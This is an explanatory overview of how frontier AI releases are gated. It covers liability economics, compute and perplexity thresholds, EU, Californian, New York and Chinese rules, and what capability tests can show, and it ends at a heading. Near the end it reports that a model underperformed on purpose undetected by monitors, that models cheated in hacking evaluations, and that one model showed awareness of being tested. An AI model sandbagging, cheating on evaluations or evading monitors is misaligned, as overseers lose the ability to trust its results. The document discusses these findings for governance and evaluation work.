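# Pre-deployment gatekeeping of AI capabilities: who decides what to release and on what evidence

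## What a release gate is and how AI models came to face one

A release gate is a point that an AI model may not pass until someone has judged evidence about it. When a company finishes training a model, someone has to decide who may use it, and answer for that decision if the model then helps somebody break into a hospital's computers. The company can keep the model for its own staff, give it to a few chosen partners, offer it to the public as an online service, or publish it for anyone to copy.

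Gates matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Only a few companies make them. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta became known for publishing its Llama models for others to download. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, also test frontier models, usually by agreement with the developer. CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

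### The parts of a gate

Release gates differ widely in who runs them but have the same working parts. Most of these parts appear in a proposal for "release gate regulation", a term Belfield (2024) used in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

The trigger is the rule for which models must stop. Belfield's rule gives extra scrutiny to any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He would rather use the model's abilities, but he uses operations because developers can count them in advance, while they often discover abilities only after training or even after release. The evidence is whatever the decider looks at. Here it is the company's own safety tests, and later tests by outsiders such as the government institutes. It could also be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

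The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. Under Belfield's scheme, a regulator could hold back a model if tests do not demonstrate that the model and its safeguards (the measures that limit what users can get from it) are together acceptably safe and secure. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because inconclusive tests are grounds for holding the model back. If the regulator had to show that the model was dangerous, the developer could release it after the same inconclusive tests.

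The decider is the person or body that makes the final decision on release. In Belfield's account this is a regulator, but in practice it has mostly been the developer. A developer that tests its own model and decides whether to release it is self-screening. In external screening, an outside body runs tests, judges the developer's evidence or makes the decision. The two can be combined, as when an outside laboratory tests the model and the developer decides. Besides approving or refusing a release, Belfield's regulator could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training on different data. A decider can also approve a model for some users and refuse it to others.

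Proposals for gates can easily leave out the default rule, which determines whether a model is released or stays held if time runs out before a decision. Suppose a reviewer has 30 days and on the thirtieth has finished half its tests. If the default is release, an understaffed reviewer clears models by being slow, and if the default is to hold, the same reviewer can keep a product off the market without finding anything wrong with it. The last part of a gate is appeal, which lets somebody else review the decision. A company that a regulator turns down might go to court, but it is less obvious where a member of the public could go if they think a company cleared its own model too early.

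A decision-maker can release a model that should have been held back (a false clearance) or hold back one that should have been released (a false hold). A stricter standard of proof makes false clearances rarer but false holds more common, and only better evidence reduces both. False holds are also harder to notice. A false clearance may lead to an attack with victims, whereas a hospital will seldom learn that a withheld model would have found flaws in its software. Holding a model back also removes some of the evidence about whether the decision was right, because nobody sees what the public would have done with the model.

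### Forms of release, and which ones a developer can undo

How much harm results from wrongly clearing a model for release depends on whether the developer can withdraw it. That depends on who has the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
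|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes |
| Selected partners | Chosen outsiders, such as researchers or security firms | Yes, as long as the weights stay with the developer |
| Public access through a service | Anyone who signs up; the model runs on computers the developer controls | Yes, though users keep whatever they have already got from it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | No |

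A staged release starts with a few users, or with a weaker version, and widens step by step. The pauses between steps give the developer time to watch for misuse and do research, but a leak can cut them short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked 12 days later. The "yes" in the table therefore assumes that the developer can keep the weights secret. In 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or a dishonest employee.

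Internal deployment is the easiest form of release to reverse, and it gets the least scrutiny. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reported that companies have become more open about their external releases, but outsiders know far less about how they decide on internal use. Yet companies often use their newest systems internally first.

### Why not leave it to the courts

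A country could also let companies release models without a gate and make them pay for any damage. Economists who study accidents have long asked whether this works. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that decide the answer: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what the system costs to run. He put the argument into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

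In the model a company spends an amount x on care. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, and an accident does harm h. Society does best if the company picks the x that minimises

x + p(x) · h

which means spending on care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that fears only a lawsuit does a different sum. If q is the chance that someone sues after an accident, and y is everything the company owns, it minimises

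x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

The two expressions are the same when a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company takes too little care. With assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, it acts as if it could do at most $30,000 of harm, even when the actual harm would be $100,000.

Regulation in this model is a kind of gate, because a company must meet a standard of care before it may operate. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the riskier ones. Shavell gave an example in which harms range evenly from $10,000 to $100,000 and the best single standard is $86.12 of care. Liability alone works better than that standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a suit, and also at $70,000 and 65%, but the standard works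 better at $60,000 and 50%.

Frontier models look more like the cases where liability fails. An attack on a power grid could cost more than the developer owns, and victims of a break-in may never learn that the intruder used a model, let alone whose. Shavell's examples of such risks were nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects.

It is harder to judge whether knowledge favours liability or regulation. The developer trained the model and can test it for longer than anybody else, which favours liability. But Shavell also considered a danger that the regulator understands and companies underestimate, which strengthens the case for regulation. A government with secret intelligence about what hostile hackers are attempting may be in that position. Shavell's regulator also has to set a single standard because it lacks information about individual cases, and a gate that examines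 each model separately provides some of that information. The drawback is administrative, because screening takes time and money for every model, including the harmless ones, whereas courts cost money only once there is harm.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that combining screening with lawsuits is generally best. In his example, where companies own $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a suit, the ideal regulatory standard falls to $70 because the threat of a suit pushes most companies above it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer later gave a reason for regulation to block lawsuits. Courts, like regulators, make mistakes, so if an activity is worth more to society than the harm careless firms might do, it may be better to spare firms the suits. For AI, blocking lawsuits would make it much worse to clear a dangerous model by mistake, since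 nobody could sue over a model that had passed.

### From GPT-2 to the spring of 2026

The best-known early release gate in AI was self-imposed. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It withheld the model to gain time, and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work.

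OpenAI then released larger versions one by one. In May, when it published the second size and gave the two biggest to selected partners, it listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would copy the model, signs of misuse, and demand for good uses. It set no threshold for any of them, so outsiders could not have predicted what finding would stop the next release.

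In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported results from the company's partners. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting machine-written text was right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%. The company saw the findings as reasons for caution but still released the third size of the model. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some had deliberately copied the staged approach. This restraint was short-lived, and others had already released larger models by November, when OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* completed the series. OpenAI presented the exercise mainly as a test case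 for future developers.

OpenAI chose the early users of GPT-2 itself, and a researcher who depends on a company for access has a reason to withhold unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose the early users instead.

Governments first relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies pledged to the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that where the pledges referred to particular systems,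 they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which excluded everything already on sale.

The next round, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a standard of proof. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 initial signatories, including Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a risk below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, makes clear that each company would decide for itself what was intolerable. Governments had not agreed on thresholds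 either, but 27 countries committed in Seoul to start working on shared ones.

Some companies already had frameworks. According to Belfield, the early ones sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and set stricter requirements for each higher level. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers stop release when a model reaches a threshold, while others let the model proceed with stronger protections. Many left no safety margin in case tests missed something.

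Official testing also began as a voluntary arrangement. NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public access to the results.

In 2026, the hacking ability of AI models changed the US government's interest in their release. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could be used against a state's own networks, and the state may also want to use it for defence or attack. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of this ability. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted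 partners get them. Compliance is voluntary, and the order creates no licence. The administration nevertheless required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. By July, the Congressional Research Service was asking Congress to consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests of some models before release.

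## Which models must be screened, and what the law asks of them

Like Belfield, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York chose a trigger based on the number of operations it takes to train a model. Engineers call this training compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

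N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

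Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens of training data to reach the 10²⁶ threshold with a model of that size.

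For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly suggest that the EU's rules for the largest models applied.

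A developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can count the operations in advance, which was Belfield's reason for using them. An inspector can also check the figure against chip-hours. Nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous, and a university laboratory can tell at once that it has nothing to file. Compute also correlates with ability, at least on average. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how a model's prediction error falls along a smooth power-law curve as parameters, data and compute grow.

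### Why the count has drifted away from ability

That curve describes one way of training, and developers keep finding more efficient ones. They measure the gain as a "compute multiplier". Anthropic cofounder Tom Brown told investors that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). With a multiplier of 4, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take 5 × 10²⁵ and drop out of California's category, though it would be just as capable.

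On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that McCandlish also said reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

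A lower threshold would help for a while, but the same multipliers would make it less effective too, and each cut would bring in more models that are far from the frontier.

After a model has learned to predict text (pretraining), developers put it through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. This can add a great deal of ability. The EU and California both count the operations used in this stage towards their totals, but that helps only if each operation adds about as much ability as one in pretraining. Neither total accounts for the ability users add afterwards by giving the model software tools or longer thinking time.

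### Triggers that look at ability

The alternative is to define the frontier by what models can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among others, does this explicitly and sets no compute threshold. Companies' own safety frameworks are also based on capabilities, as is the classified threshold for hacking ability that the US government adopted in 2026. The drawback is that somebody has to test a model to find out whether it must be screened, and a weak test lets a model that should be screened avoid screening entirely.

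In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that sits somewhere between compute and ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* makes the case for perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Testers feed the model a passage and record the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next. The average over T tokens is the model's loss, or log-perplexity:

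loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p

A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's code. Assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a geometric average probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, which corresponds to 40%. A later model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began solving open math problems that OpenAI's staff had been giving earlier models for more than a year.

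Pachocki argues that new abilities keep appearing as the loss falls, though nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with something better than today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He also wants shared rules for testing a model beyond that limit, and for attacking its safety case, to be in place by the time anyone first uses it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

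Perplexity does fix the main fault of compute as a measure. When a developer finds a way to train the same model with a quarter of the operations, the compute total falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, made much the same point in a personal capacity, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

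Comparing models from different companies is harder because each company measures loss on its own data. Pachocki listed this first among the weaknesses of his idea, and PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised it too. In the figures Anthropic published in reply, its first Claude, from March 2023, scores 0.313, which would beat every model OpenAI has ever built if the two companies' figures were comparable. An industry limit would need a common set of test texts that no developer had trained on, and probably an outsider to run the test.

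### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published those figures on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. I think the most serious drawback for a trigger is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all.

 The evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets out:

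| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The ability score is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern, rising from 130 to 140.5 in ability with the same loss of 0.279. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. A trigger set just below GPT-4 would have missed nearly everything OpenAI did in that time.

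Kaplan also thinks pretraining loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and the model would have a worse loss but perform just as well after reinforcement learning. The worse loss wouldn't hurt sales, whereas making a model look weak on a broad ability index would mean selling a weaker product or lying about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game perplexity, and suggest that one could surely build an extremely capable model without the letter Z. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, and would welcome a limit on it as one measure among several.

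His remaining objection is that developers who may not improve pretraining will push reinforcement learning harder on smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan offered some evidence that bigger pretrained models behave better. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2, the best-behaved, also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. Kaplan himself called it preliminary.

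These objections apply more strongly to a limit on development than to a trigger for screening. A developer that hits a limit must stop, which gives it a strong reason to game the number, while one that hits a trigger only has to submit to a review. A trigger can also use several measures at once, so that a model is held for review if it crosses any of them. For example, o3 would not trigger a review based on loss but would trigger one based on ability. Kaplan similarly proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding ability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

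### Where the law demands disclosure

Under the four main legal regimes, whether a model is covered depends on compute or on the kind of service a company offers. No government has yet made perplexity a legal criterion. Only China's regime requires permission before release.

| Law | Trigger | What the developer files, and when | Who reads it | Can anyone refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model meets the threshold or will meet it; under the Code, a safety report by release | The Commission's AI Office | Not in advance; the Commission can later restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
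| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by release | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same compute and revenue lines | Much the same as in California | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
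| China's generative AI filing | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | A safety assessment and supporting test material, before launch | Provincial and national offices of the Cyberspace Administration | Yes |

Of the three laws that rely on disclosure, the European one comes closest to a gate. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", though its developer can try to convince the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach, an option that California's law lacks. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

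The Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the Act. It is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show its compliance by other means. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to proceed with a model that does not meet them. They must send the AI Office a full safety report by the time they put the model on the market, so the Office may not see the report before release. In some cases, they may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.

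The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The burden of proof differs from the one in Belfield's scheme. The Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has given it serious and substantiated grounds for concern, so a model stays on sale if the evaluation is inconclusive.

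California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Each company writes its own framework and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow it. A company that releases a dangerous model while fully following a lax framework has not broken this part of the law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

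Companies have responded by writing documents specifically for regulators. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) for both California and the EU, and it covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains a separate document and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, argues that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main safety policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment, as Mowshowitz relates in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If he is right, a regulator could find Anthropic compliant while the company used an untested model in its own research.

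SB 53 covers a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company like Anthropic can remain subject to the framework duty even when a later model falls below that threshold. The release report is required only for models above the threshold, so a record-setting model below it could be released without one. It is hard to tell from McCandlish's disclosure how many Claude models this affects, because California adds later training to the original run and 机器之心 describes the disclosed figures as covering single runs.

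New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act, which forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk first, but the state could have sued them if it disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and rewrote the law to resemble California's, but New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents (72 hours) and higher fines for repeat violations (up to $3 million). California's governor had vetoed a bill with a comparable ban, SB 1047, in 2024.

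### Where the law demands permission

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a safety assessment and a filing from any company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people. The company submits its material to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, where officials examine it and can test the model. The national office makes the final decision, and the company may not launch until the filing goes through. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, however powerful they are.

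The pass marks come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered *GB/T 45654-2025* and in effect since November 2025. Its catalogue entry lists it as "recommended", but its introduction states that it supports the filing process. Some of the companies tested against the standard also helped to draft it. The drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

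| What the assessor checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers free of all 31 listed risks | At least 90% |
| Training data free of illegal or unhealthy content, checked by hand on at least 4,000 items | At least 96% |
| Training data, checked by software on at least a tenth of the total | At least 98% |
| Illegal or unhealthy content in any one data source | No more than 5% |

The 90% applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones, which partly explains why the standard allows one failure in ten. Companies draw the questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers every listed risk, and they update it monthly. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The questions it should answer are there to prevent a model from passing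 by refusing everything.

The 31 risks begin with incitement to subvert state power and include discrimination, copyright infringement, defamation and breaches of privacy. A few, such as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, could overlap with what Western frameworks call catastrophic risk. But the test assesses the content of a model's answers, and none of its pass marks measures whether the model could help someone break into a power company or make a pathogen. A model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview might well pass if its answers on political topics were acceptable.

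Most other countries have neither kind of gate. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 governments using public information up to the end of August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy frontier AI.

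## What tests before release can and cannot show

When a rule requires a review before a model's release, someone has to judge what people could do with the model, usually from a few days or weeks of testing. Nobody can test the feared harm directly. A developer worried that its model could help someone start an epidemic has to test something smaller and safer, then use the result to estimate that risk.

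### From a feared harm to a score

The reasoning starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), describes how companies work with specialists to turn threat models into tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the steps in its testing of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. One threat is that a novice could use the model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle for a novice is laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn at the bench and seldom write down. It therefore had scientists write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, introduce mistakes, and write three questions about each procedure. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the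 test, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%. From this and three similar tests, OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as able to give a novice meaningful help.

Each of those steps can go wrong. The main obstacle might be buying the materials without anyone noticing. Someone who gets a correct answer about a failed experiment may still be unable to carry out the experiment. The testers may also have missed the model's best work, so their results depend partly on elicitation, the effort they put into bringing out its full ability with better prompts, software tools, more computing time or further training.

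Refusals make elicitation harder, because a model that declines to answer looks the same in the score as a model that doesn't know.

| Biology test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
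| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the 60-question test, these percentages equal 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. Astra needed 48 to reach the threshold. OpenAI counts the 16 as successes, which puts Astra comfortably above it. Counting them as failures would leave Astra well short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the total, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's method is more cautious because it can overstate the model's ability but not understate it.

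Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this in its tests of more advanced biology, though the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary model on one of them.

### What a question benchmark leaves out

Question sets are easy to run and to repeat on many models. Late in 2026 the company Scale AI and the US government's CAISSI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question had a possible harmful use, they mostly answered it. Scale had expected them to refuse more often where the risk was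 high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale's research lead said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it, so DualChem cannot measure it alone, because the benchmark tests only models. A model that scores 67% might add little for a user who could find the same answers in a textbook. A novice also cannot easily tell which third of the answers is wrong. The finding about refusals is firmer, since asking a model a list of questions is a reasonable way to find out which ones it will answer.

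Benchmarks lose value if models have already seen the answers, so Scale is keeping its questions private. OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a 2024 flaw it recalled. OpenAI suspected that familiarity with old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported, supporting the conclusion that it was much better at hacking.

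### Comparing a new model with older ones

A developer can compare a new model with an earlier one instead of measuring its danger in absolute terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer can release a model that scores below one already judged safe, and can release one that scores about the same if it uses the same safeguards. This works only if the earlier judgement was right. The comparison can also miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that the old benchmarks didn't cover. Sometimes benchmarks rank models differently. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on virology troubleshooting, but it scored 61.6% on another biology test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

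The argument over Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was largely about such comparisons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on UK AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 was on general release and no catastrophe had followed, so sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

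Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June. The researchers combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and because many of the benchmarks were too easy for both models to show a difference.

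Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into an attack. Finding new flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch found no benchmark of it that was still hard enough to be useful. Epoch instead used the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

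Epoch concluded that the model had become much better at exploiting flaws, but that its improvement at finding them was unclear and might consist mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. This distinction is useful to whoever decides on release, because an attacker must both find and exploit flaws. But much of the evidence, including the counts from April and May, came from giving the model to partners and did not exist when Anthropic made its decision.

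### Why a failed attempt is weaker evidence

Real attacks take many steps, so testers also give a model a computer and a goal and let it work as an agent. Breaking into Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, takes a long chain of actions. Epoch AI reports that Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model AISI had tried had failed all 10.

Two sets of testers can get different results from the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against the fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own staff gave Astra web access, up to 64 helper agents and plenty of time. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, although the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections and asked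 Astra to adapt the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that, with the right tools and access, the model can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, though someone who had seen only Irregular's results could have concluded otherwise.

A genuine success proves that the ability exists. A failure shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not bring it out. Suppose a decider thinks before the test that the model has some dangerous ability with probability π, and that the testers would bring it out with probability e if it were there. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

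π · (1 − e) / (1 − π · e)

A decider might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain capability. If testers would elicit that capability nine times in ten when it is present, their failure lowers the probability to 9%. If they would elicit it only six times in ten, failure lowers the probability to 29%. A genuine success would raise it to 100% in both cases.

Nobody knows e with much confidence. AISI found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computation. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. A model could also underperform on purpose, which would make e even smaller. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without getting caught, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company thinks it could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to.

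Some failures look odd enough to raise doubts about the test. In one test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model must identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%, but Astra is the stronger model in most other respects, so its score is weak reassurance that it lacks this ability.

AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts. For this reason, ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real flaws, counts an attack as successful only if a judge confirms that the model exploited the intended flaw.

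### Trials with people

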